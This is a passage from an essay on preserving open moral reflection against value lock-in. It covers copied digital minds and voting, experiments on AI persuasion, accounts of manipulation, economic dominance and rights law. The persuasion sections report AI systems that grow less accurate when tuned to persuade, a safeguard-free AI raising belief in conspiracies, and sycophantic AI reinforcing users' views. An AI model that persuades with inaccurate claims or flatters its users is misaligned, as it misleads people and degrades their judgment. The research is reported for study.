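Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or modify the principle of one person, one vote.

Limits on copying could treat digital minds and humans alike. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely respond with quotas, or make would-be parents deposit enough money to support each child. If such rules would be fair to humans with that ability, they may be fair to digital minds too. Enforcing them would be intrusive, since anyone with a large enough computer could copy minds in private. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could regulate copying, but that the surveillance required would be hard to manage. Bostrom and Shulman suggest digital inspectors that would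 report any crime they found and then forget everything else about the search.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates could instead have to share a single vote with them. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) illustrates the difficulty by describing an AI that is one person on Monday, splits into a thousand on Tuesday and merges again on Wednesday. If each copy has a full vote, the AI can gain votes by splitting just before an election. If the copies share one vote, a copy that wants an independent life has a thousandth of a vote unless it merges back, which might be like dying. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* calls some of Bostrom and Shulman's proposals too conservative and too anthropomorphic. This case supports that criticism, because “one person, one vote” assumes that people are stable, countable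 units.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), treat copied voters as a new form of the tyranny of the majority. AI votes could swamp human ones, and whoever bought the most computing power could in effect buy elections. They suggest several remedies, without choosing between them:

- denying the vote to AIs that only do a particular human's bidding, since their votes would duplicate that person's;
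- capping the share of all votes that AIs can cast;
- limiting how fast AIs can reproduce;
- requiring some random variation in the political views of new AIs, or giving them all basic liberal values.

A cap on the total AI vote protects humans better than it protects open debate. If AIs could cast at most 30% of votes and one lineage made up 99% of those AIs, that lineage would have almost the same blocking power as the ninety delegates. A cap on each lineage would prevent this, but the law would have to say when an edited copy becomes a new lineage. Designers could also get around the cap by building minds with the same preferences but no common ancestor.

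Randomly varying the values of new AIs directly reduces the incentive to create them for their votes. If each new AI votes with its maker with probability p and against with probability 1 − p, the maker gains an average of 2p − 1 votes per copy. That is one vote if p is 100%, a fifth of a vote if p is 60%, and nothing if p is 50%. Giving every new mind liberal values would suit a period of reflection less well, because it would settle in advance some of the questions people were supposed to debate.

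Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would have to be constitutional, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them. They argue that all parties should prefer such rules if gaming the vote is costly, the winner is uncertain and the contest could destroy democracy's benefits for everyone. A company that already owned most of the world's chips might be sure it would win, so the rules would be easiest to agree on before anyone had a large lead.

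### Buying hardware instead

Voting rules remove only one reason to copy digital minds. A group that gained no votes from its copies could still use them as workers or soldiers, and spend the copies' earnings on more machines.

Some voting rules would reward buying hardware instead of making copies. Hanson thinks "one em, one vote" would work badly, but that weighting votes by an em's speed seems feasible with intrusive monitoring. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so the same machines could run one em at a thousand times human speed, a thousand at human speed, or a million at a thousandth of human speed. With one vote per em, these groups would have one vote, a thousand votes and a million votes respectively. With speed weighting, each group would have a thousand votes, so nobody could gain votes by running more ems on the same machines. But anyone who bought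 twice as many machines would have twice as many votes.

Copying quotas have a similar gap, because a group that had used up its quota could still get more work out of its permitted minds by running them faster.

Goldstein and Salib are less worried about concentrated ownership. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade redistributes resources, hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies. This is reassuring if owners want to get rich, but a group that wanted to multiply its values would have less reason to sell. If it reinvested more than everyone else, the share formula would apply to its hardware. With hardware growth five percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, its share would rise from 1% to half in about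 92 years.

A limit on how much hardware each person may own would slow a group's copying, but if copies counted as people, each new copy would entitle the group to more hardware. The limit would have to apply to a whole lineage, meaning an original mind and all its copies, and inspectors would need to know whose minds were running on every large computer.

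## When does persuasion turn into lock-in?

A group that had reached its hardware limit could still spread its values by persuading existing minds. Persuasion is harder to regulate than copying, because a period of reflection consists largely of people trying to change one another's minds. MacAskill hopes that better arguments will win out over time, in which case some values will spread at the expense of others. A rule against spreading values would therefore forbid the kind of reflection that the ban on lock-in is meant to protect.

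Having no rule is also risky. Suppose one party had an advocate so persuasive that nearly everyone who talked to it agreed. The world might reach a consensus within months, and nobody could tell from the consensus alone whether the arguments were good.

### What AI persuasion can do now

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

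AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, reached 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They then reached 9.7 points, but the improvement could be due to chance.

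The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them.

AI could also change what people did. Participants in another experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had been raising money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by less than 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

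*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The training also made a small, freely available model roughly as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so persuasion at this level might not require a leading AI company's resources.

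People seem harder to persuade on questions they have already thought about a lot. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The AI moved support by only two or three points, though that is more than political advertising usually achieves. Nature Asia (2025) adds that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. None of these experiments tried to change people's most basic values, which may be even harder to change.

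### Does persuasive AI tell the truth?

In the 2025 experiments, the changes that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with about 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

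False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When researchers told a model to invent facts, it was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary information prompt. The false claims probably appear because a system that makes a great many claims runs short of good ones. But listeners offer little protection against them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether the listener felt the other side had lied.

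Developers may be able to do better. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. Adding an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to about 4.6 points, while the AI remained about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories. So an honesty rule favoured the truth, at least on questions where the facts were fairly clear. It might help less with moral questions, on which two advocates can disagree completely without either saying anything false.

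### How long the effect lasts

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The increase in donations had also disappeared. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, for example if people talked every day to an assistant that promoted a particular view, but nobody yet knows.

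A temporary change of opinion can have permanent results. Suppose the assembly of 300 delegates is voting on whether to launch settlers, which requires 200 votes. At first, 140 delegates are in favour and 160 are against. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. If the delegates responded in the same way, AI would persuade 77 opponents and the plan would pass with 217 votes. With human persuaders, it would get between 178 and 194 votes and fail. Many of the persuaded delegates might change their minds back within a year, but the settlers would already have left.

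Delegates who had studied the question for years would surely be harder to persuade than paid survey participants. The assembly could also protect itself by voting twice, ten months apart, on anything irreversible, with no campaigning in between. For reversible decisions, MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay on improving the future that commitments be explicitly temporary and lapse unless renewed. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years so that no generation could bind the next.

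### A changed opinion and a closed mind

Two people might both put their agreement with a proposal at 80 out of 100, even though one would drop to 40 on hearing a better argument and the other would stay at 80 whatever anyone said. Only the first is still taking part in the reflection, but the surveys wouldn't show the difference. To detect it, researchers would have to persuade one group of something, wait, present a strong case for the other side to that group and to a group nobody had persuaded, and compare how far each group moved.

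None of these studies did that, though Costello and his co-authors came close. In their first experiment, an AI without its usual safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below where it had started. In a later experiment, one participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10%.

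These people were clearly still open to argument, and some may have been too ready to believe whatever they had heard last. But the correction came straight after the persuasion and began by admitting deceit, which no real propagandist would do. The result shows that one conversation did not close people's minds, but it doesn't show what ten years of conversations would do.

Resistance to persuasion can also grow with experience. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people complied with a deceptive AI less and less over successive questions, while their compliance with a truthful AI stayed stable.

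Other studies have measured something closer to openness, separately from opinion. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. Both people became more willing to let political opponents express and promote their views, but neither changed their position on the policy. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers warned some participants that a chatbot was politically biased before it tried to correct their misconceptions about economics. The stronger warning made people somewhat less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. Defending people against persuasion may therefore make them slightly less open-minded, even if the persuader is right.

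### Manipulation and indoctrination

Philosophers have long tried to say which ways of changing someone's mind are illegitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys several definitions of manipulation and finds problems with all of them.

One account holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Hardly any everyday tactic does this completely. Someone who is guilt-tripped still deliberates, but with a misplaced feeling of guilt. A broader definition that included every non-rational influence would count dressing smartly for a job interview as manipulation.

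Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not, and could not easily become, aware of. This definition excludes a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager hides nothing. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers deception and playing on a supposed weakness. It includes more of the familiar cases but doesn't make clear what the two have in common.

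Another popular view is that manipulation is trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator believes are the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that this view fails in the most important cases. The view is also hard to apply to an AI system, which may have no opinion about how people ought to think.

Philosophers of education have had a parallel debate about indoctrination. Antony Flew identified it by its content, unproven doctrines taught as known facts. John White and Ivan Snook looked at the teacher's intention. White thought the indoctrinator wants a child's belief to be unshakable, and Snook thought the indoctrinator wants the child to believe regardless of the evidence. Others have concentrated on methods, such as drilling students and punishing them for asking questions. More recently, Eamonn Callan and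 Dylan Arena have defined indoctrination largely by its result, a closed mind.

The disagreements between these accounts show up in three cases:

- An AI advocate says only true things and announces whom it works for, but is far more persuasive than any human.
- A personal assistant quietly leaves out news and arguments that its user would dislike.
- A school trains children never to doubt what it teaches.

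| Account | Honest advocate | Filtering assistant | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason | No | No | Partly |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless the user knows about the filter | No |
| Plays on a weakness | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Indoctrination by intention | No | Only if the designer wants fixed beliefs | Yes |
| Indoctrination by result | Not if listeners can still change their minds | Possibly, after long use | Yes, if the training works |

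The advocate is the hardest case. Nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and listeners may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. That looks like exploiting a weakness, though a human barrister with an excellent memory does much the same. The advocate looks worse under Moti Gorin's definition of manipulation, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. In the 2025 experiments, one training method had the AI draft at least a dozen replies and send the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. An advocate built this way could say only true things and still choose them without regard to whether they were good reasons.

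The filtering assistant shows why it is too narrow to target only attacks on reason. Suppose there are twenty equally strong pieces of evidence on a question, ten on each side, and each one doubles or halves the odds. Someone who starts at 50% and sees all twenty should end at 50%. If the assistant shows only the ten favourable ones, the odds double ten times and confidence rises to 99.9%, even though the user has reasoned perfectly from the evidence shown.

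*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats flattery by AI as a biased selection of evidence. In its experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sets of numbers, and those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident between the first round and the third. People who were shown random examples of the true rule saw numbers that contradicted their guesses. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Users whose AI took their side were less inclined to make amends. These effects can occur without anyone intending to indoctrinate, since a company may only want its customers to enjoy the product.

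Of the three, the school is the clearest threat to a reflection, and the accounts of indoctrination explain this better than most accounts of manipulation do. The school hides nothing and may even advertise its methods. It also need not bypass reason altogether, because it could teach pupils a clever answer to every objection.

### A test of openness

People guarding a reflection do not need a complete theory of manipulation. They need to know whether those on the receiving end can still take part afterwards, and the accounts of indoctrination by result suggest three conditions:

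1. Access: the person can hear rival arguments from people who believe them, made about as skilfully as the original ones.
2. Exit: the person can stop listening, or leave the group, without losing their home, income or family.
3. Revision: the person would still change their mind if they met a good enough reason, and could act on the change.

The honest advocate meets the condition of access if its opponents have advocates of similar quality. If only one side has such an AI, the audience may hear the other side's case but never hear it argued well. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the AI might also tilt a debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Whether the condition is met therefore depends partly on who owns the most persuasive AIs.

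The filtering assistant fails on access, unless its user knows about the filter and can easily turn it off. Someone who asks for a month without political news has lost nothing permanent. But if the assistant also handles the user's work, friendships and money, leaving it may become so hard that it fails on exit too. The school fails on revision, and its graduates may remain closed-minded even after they move away and can read whatever they like.

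Revision is the most important condition and the hardest to check. Someone who refuses to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4 is not closed-minded, so a tester cannot just count how often people change their answers. A fairer test would be to ask people beforehand what evidence would change their minds, then check whether it does when they encounter it. People who had directly edited their own convictions would fail this test, however many arguments they agreed to hear.

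The test does not identify every wrong. A guilt trip that wins one vote may be shabby, but it locks nothing in if the voter can think it over and vote differently next time. Persuasion can also fail the test but affect too few people to count as defection. A school that fails it wrongs its 200 pupils but leaves the rest of the world free to continue the debate, whereas a single assistant used by most of humanity could narrow the debate for everyone.

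### The objection from ordinary upbringing

Nearly every childhood looks like indoctrination under these conditions. A four-year-old cannot compare religions or leave home. Parents have to teach children not to hit people long before the children can follow an argument about it, and they rarely present the opposing view.

It would be more reasonable to apply the test when the child grows up. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", which adults must hold in trust for them until they can use it. On this view, parents may teach their own faith or politics as true, as long as their child will be able to question it as an adult. The school in the example fails the test because it aims to remove that ability.

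The reply leaves some difficulties unresolved, since openness, like lock-in, has no sharp threshold. Most parents hope that their children will find slavery unthinkable, and few people would call that a failure of education. A school can explain why slavery was wrong and let its pupils read what its defenders wrote. The defenders will persuade hardly any of them, but the pupils will know the reasons for what they believe. Yet some children will hold the belief because of those reasons and others only because slavery horrifies them, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

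### Would the enforcer have to judge speech?

Anyone judging whether people had fair access to rival arguments has to decide which rivals deserve a hearing. An official with that power could influence the outcome of the reflection more than any advocate. A rule that AI may say only true things has the same problem. Costello and his co-authors checked claims with another AI system, which is harmless in an experiment, but people would have reason to seek control of an enforcer's fact-checker.

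Some safeguards don't require judging what anyone says. A speed limit on AI advocates would apply equally to every side, and in the 2026 experiments it removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But participants felt they had learned less from the slower AI, and a speed limit would not stop one system from holding a million slow conversations at once. Warnings have smaller drawbacks. In two studies with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief general warning about AI's persuasive power made AI less persuasive, though warnings may also make people less willing to hear a challenge. The enforcer could also guarantee a right to leave any group or switch off any assistant, and could delay irreversible votes.

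The enforcer could look for signs of lock-in across the population instead of in particular speeches. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, diversity of opinion began to fall before the group became locked in, so a sustained drop might serve as an early warning. But opinions also converge when people discover something true, and the enforcer would still have to examine the arguments to tell that from lock-in.

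## Can one group's lock-in end reflection for everyone else?

Local lock-in happens when values become permanently fixed within one group or territory that does not control the rest of the world. Suppose a country teaches all its children never to doubt its constitution and puts loyal machines in charge of enforcing it. Its people will take no further part in the reflection. If they are 1% of humanity, the other 99% lose those participants but can still decide what to do with everything the country doesn't own.

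The case for enforcement assumes that a single defection can end reflection for everyone. That would be true if the country had a decisive strategic advantage, because it could impose its constitution on everyone else. Even then, reflection might not stop. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill allows that a world dictator might later give up power or think at length about how to use it. He considers such reflection less likely than under open debate, because a dictator never has to justify his views to an opponent. Everyone else could keep reflecting only if the dictator allowed it.

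Without such an advantage, the country has to affect outsiders in some other way. It could outgrow them until it dominates, take a permanent share of resources, frighten them into locking in their own values, or veto agreements that need its consent.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could come to dominate without attacking anyone. He looks only at the economics and sets aside the possibility that others would intervene by force.

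Economic growth has recently been roughly exponential. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. His simplest model is

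Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output, growing at 6% and 4% a year.

| Years | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share | Larger bloc's doubling time |
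|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 12 years |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 4.6 years |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 14 months |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 5.5 months |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% | 17 days |

The smaller bloc has nearly tripled its output and has not been attacked, yet it has become economically irrelevant. A month later, the equation gives the larger bloc infinite output. No real economy can have that, so the result depends on how fast growth can get before it reaches physical limits. Davidson thinks it plausible that, with the best possible technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double within weeks.

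Trade makes outgrowing the world harder, because countries that trade with one another grow as a unit. If the United States had 25% of world output and cut itself off, the other 75% could outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half to start with. Davidson points out that the United States and its allies already have that much together, and that the leader in AI might reach it alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. (A share of 25% can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, it would go from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of 73%.)

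Cutting off trade would also be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. In one of Davidson's examples, everyone's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. A leader might accept that loss, or threaten to cut off trade to get terms that still let it pull ahead.

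Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. No country has most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials, either. American AI systems might instruct German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson can imagine that happening after a coup, or if a group of democracies extended today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian rivals. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself, but he is unsure whether it would make that effort.

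A single company would find it much harder. Davidson imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake everyone else within nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. He originally expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, though he now finds faster doubling more plausible than he did then.

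*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a more detailed model of a leader and a follower, which tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Over thousands of combinations of assumptions, early leads either faded as technology spread or compounded into extreme dominance. A leader could pull away even without AI that rapidly improves itself, by learning to make better AI from using it widely and spending the profits on more hardware. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and does what its operators want, so it shows that lasting dominance is possible but not how likely it is.

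Members of a bloc might refuse to try to outgrow outsiders if they foresaw that some of them could be left behind next. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology could reassure them, and members whose values had been permanently fixed would have especially good reason to trust one another. Local lock-in could therefore remove one reason for restraint.

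### Taking a permanent share

An economic lead may not last, because others can catch up once the leader runs out of things to discover. But suppose a country has 90% of world output because of its technology, and claims 90% of the solar system's resources while it is ahead. Davidson points out that it would keep its 90% share even after everyone else had the same technology.

It is less clear whether a country could take more than its existing share. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others saw that a larger claim would let it dominate them. But if it arrived first, it might get over 90%.

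If the country's share stayed fixed and left the others secure, their reflection could continue, but it couldn't decide how to use that share. Trade might reduce the loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that two groups would have nothing to trade if each wanted as many resources as possible, valued every extra unit equally and didn't mind when it got them. Goldstein and Salib reply that the groups could still gain by specialising. One might study propulsion while the other studied how to turn matter into computers, leaving both with more usable resources. This would make both the reflecting majority and the defector richer, but the defector would still have the same values.

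### Frightening others into following

A group too small to dominate anyone might still end the reflection by setting off other defections. Suppose there are ten governments, and the first locks in its values for reasons of its own. The second will do the same if one other government has, the third if two have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten then lock in their values, although nine would have waited if the first had. If the second government had required two defections instead of one, only the first would have locked in its values. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this kind of model in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one does not.

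At the end of the cascade, ten sets of values survive and no power dominates, but nobody is reflecting any more. Whether this happens depends on how threatening the first lock-in looks. A country that fixed its values would alarm few people if it stayed the same size, but it would be more frightening if it were also growing unusually fast, even if it had no plans to dominate anyone. Sytsma distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so, and finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by waiting until it is large. Rivals would therefore have to respond before they could be sure what the country intended.

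Moral conviction could also make a government more willing to lock in its values. MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that leaders might think it morally reckless to leave their values unprotected when a fascist regime could one day take over. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would also have a selfish reason, since they would enjoy the benefits of power for much longer.

### Refusing consent

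Unanimous agreement is hard to reach even when every party is open to persuasion. If each of 20 parties independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to a plan, the chance that all of them agree is 36%. With 100 parties, it is 0.6%. The parties can revise the plan and try again, but a party that has permanently fixed its opposition will refuse every time.

How much one group's lock-in matters to the others depends on whether they can go ahead without that group. Under the Articles of Confederation, any amendment needed the consent of all thirteen American states. When Congress sought the power to tax imports in 1781, Rhode Island's refusal was enough to defeat the proposal. The drafters of the Constitution avoided this problem by letting it take effect among any nine states that ratified it. Rhode Island did not ratify until May 1790, soon after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

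People reflecting together could similarly agree on how to use their own territory and ignore a country that refused to take part. But they could not keep a region of space permanently empty if that country was able and determined to settle it. The country could therefore prevent them from carrying out some of their conclusions, though not from finishing their reflection.

### Lock-in escape velocity

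A local lock-in that is harmless now may not stay harmless, because its rulers might reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", using ten years of secure power to obtain another twenty, then forty. Permanent lock-in doesn't need to be possible when this process begins. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a dictator who reaches AGI during the second of these periods and uses it to stay in power indefinitely.

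Rulers reach escape velocity only if their hold on power improves quickly enough, and longer periods alone don't ensure that. If they have a 90% chance of surviving each period, their chance of surviving ten in a row is only 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero as more periods pass. But if their risk of losing power halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of ruling forever.

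MacAskill suggests that a group might at first secure only its own position and later start to fix particular laws. To survive its neighbours, a local regime would also need strong defences or a growing share of world power.

### Could the loss be only partial?

In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi give reasons to think that a lasting local lock-in might reduce only the value of what the group controls. They argue against the view that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. Different groups may end up controlling different parts of the universe, and even if one way of using matter and energy is vastly better than the rest, some groups might adopt it while others don't. The future could then have any fraction of the best achievable value, depending on how much each group controls.

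If a defector permanently takes a share s of all resources and produces value d per unit, while everyone else produces r, the average value per unit is

s × d + (1 − s) × r

Suppose the best possible use of resources is worth 1 and reflection would lead people to uses worth 0.8. If a defector takes 5% of the resources and produces nothing of value, the average falls from 0.8 to 0.76. Each defection would then add to the loss, as each failure to cut emissions does, rather than ruin everything, as one failure does in polio eradication.

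This makes enforcement harder to justify. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but make the whole future 5% less valuable through authoritarian control. Humanity would be better off without it, since a 99% chance of the full value is worth more than a certainty of 95%. An enforcer of the reflection could also do more harm than good. If there is a 10% chance that some group will lock away a tenth of all resources, preventing this saves an expected 1%, which would not justify an enforcer that makes the future 5% less valuable.

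A defector that produces something bad can do damage out of proportion to its share of resources. In the example above, if the 5% went to creating suffering twenty times as bad per unit as the best use is good, the average would be −0.24. MacAskill and Assadi also consider the view that value has an upper limit, so that a modest share of resources could be enough for a nearly perfect future. A harmless defector would then reduce the future's value very little, but one that created enough suffering could still make the future bad overall.

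The partial-loss view also requires the defector's share to stay fixed. If star systems are easy to defend, a small group can keep its territory forever, but its neighbours can keep theirs too. If a group can go on conquering or outgrowing others, its initial share is a poor measure of the eventual loss.

### Would any institution become dominant?

Goldstein and Salib doubt that any group would gain enough power to lock in its values for everyone. They note that the lock-in described by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman depends on a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. In liberal democracies, elections, separated powers and individual rights work against the rise of one. If AGI emerges in such societies, Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path to dominance. Groups with different values could in theory strike a permanent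 bargain and have AI enforce it, but they can already make contracts and laws of varying length and strength, and it isn't clear why they would prefer a permanent one.

Goldstein and Salib also think closed groups are at a competitive disadvantage. A moral visionary who retreats to the desert to avoid unwelcome truths may die without followers, while an evangelist who talks to everyone spreads his ideas but risks being persuaded in turn. A country that shut out foreign arguments might fall behind, so its lock-in would stay local. They recognise that this disadvantage favours moral progress only if open exchange helps true ideas spread, rather than merely catchy ones. The disadvantage might also be small for a country whose AI systems could import chip designs while filtering out moral philosophy.

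Their case is stronger within countries than between them. Voters and courts can restrain the American government, but no electorate or court has comparable power over the United States and China together. A democracy could remain liberal at home while outgrowing everyone else, and its institutions might not survive. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. The absence of a dominant institution so far is also weak evidence about a world in which growth keeps accelerating, because past leads did not compound as they do in Davidson's model.

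Yet Davidson gives Goldstein and Salib some support. He expects American companies to compete to spread their technology abroad, and thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies in order to dominate them. Whether a country could outgrow the world therefore depends largely on whether its government would restrain its own exporters for long enough. Existing controls on AI chips show that governments will sometimes restrict exports to rivals, but outgrowing the world would take much broader and more costly restrictions.

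### Which local lock-ins end the reflection?

The answer depends on what a group can do to outsiders, and on whether its power is growing.

| Local lock-in | Effect on everyone else's reflection |
|---|---|
| A closed community that neither expands nor threatens anyone | Leaves it intact, apart from the loss of the community's own ideas |
| A country that permanently keeps 5% of resources and stays within them | Removes that 5% from what it can decide |
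| A holdout whose cooperation a global project needs | Prevents people from carrying out that project |
| A minor power that alarms its rivals | Ends it if enough of them follow |
| A regime whose hold on power keeps improving | Little at first, but ends it if the regime can also expand until it dominates |
| A bloc with over half of world output that keeps its technology to itself | Ends it if growth accelerates enough and nobody intervenes in time |

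A single defection therefore ends reflection for everyone else only in some cases, and an enforcer might not know at first whether it faced one of them. Sytsma recommends watching how quickly a leader is expanding its use of AI and its investment in hardware, and whether wider use is improving its AI. Those signs are better evidence of the danger to outsiders than the group's beliefs are. An enforcer could let a community fix its values permanently while still limiting how much hardware or territory it acquired.

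## Would a ban violate freedom of conscience and association?

A community that had fixed its values might resent even limits on its hardware and territory. Its members could say that they have harmed nobody. They settled their convictions, found others who shared them and built a way of life together, and liberal rights exist largely to protect people who do this. An enforcer would forbid them to finish the project because humanity is still debating what is valuable, even though they never asked for that debate and believe they already know the answer. Most people would call it persecution if a government forbade monks to take lifelong vows until philosophers had agreed on what is valuable.

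Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects that MacAskill and his movement have made themselves humanity's legislators without anyone's authority or consent. He points out that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values came from conquest. He would rather look for institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse, and a body with the power to enforce a ban worldwide would itself resemble an empire.

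A ban limited to clear cases of defection would not interfere with most of the community's life, since private belief doesn't reduce anyone else's options. But an enforcer would be tempted to go further, because people who cannot change their minds may block votes for centuries or take their values somewhere nobody can follow.

### What human rights law protects

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (United Nations, 1966) protects having a belief more strongly than acting on it. It bans coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of their choice. A state may, however, limit worship, observance, practice and teaching by law where necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the fundamental rights of others. According to BYU's *ICCPR Article 18*, 174 countries had ratified the Covenant by 2024.

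The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993), an authoritative interpretation of the article, allows no limits on the freedom to hold a belief. Article 4 lets governments suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but not this one. Governments also may not force people to reveal what they believe, so inspectors could not question citizens to find out whose convictions were fixed. The Committee also objects to policies that pressure believers by restricting their education, employment or political rights. An assembly that expelled delegates merely because no argument could change their minds would probably violate this rule. If a state adopted the reflection as its official ideology, it could not discriminate against people who rejected it.

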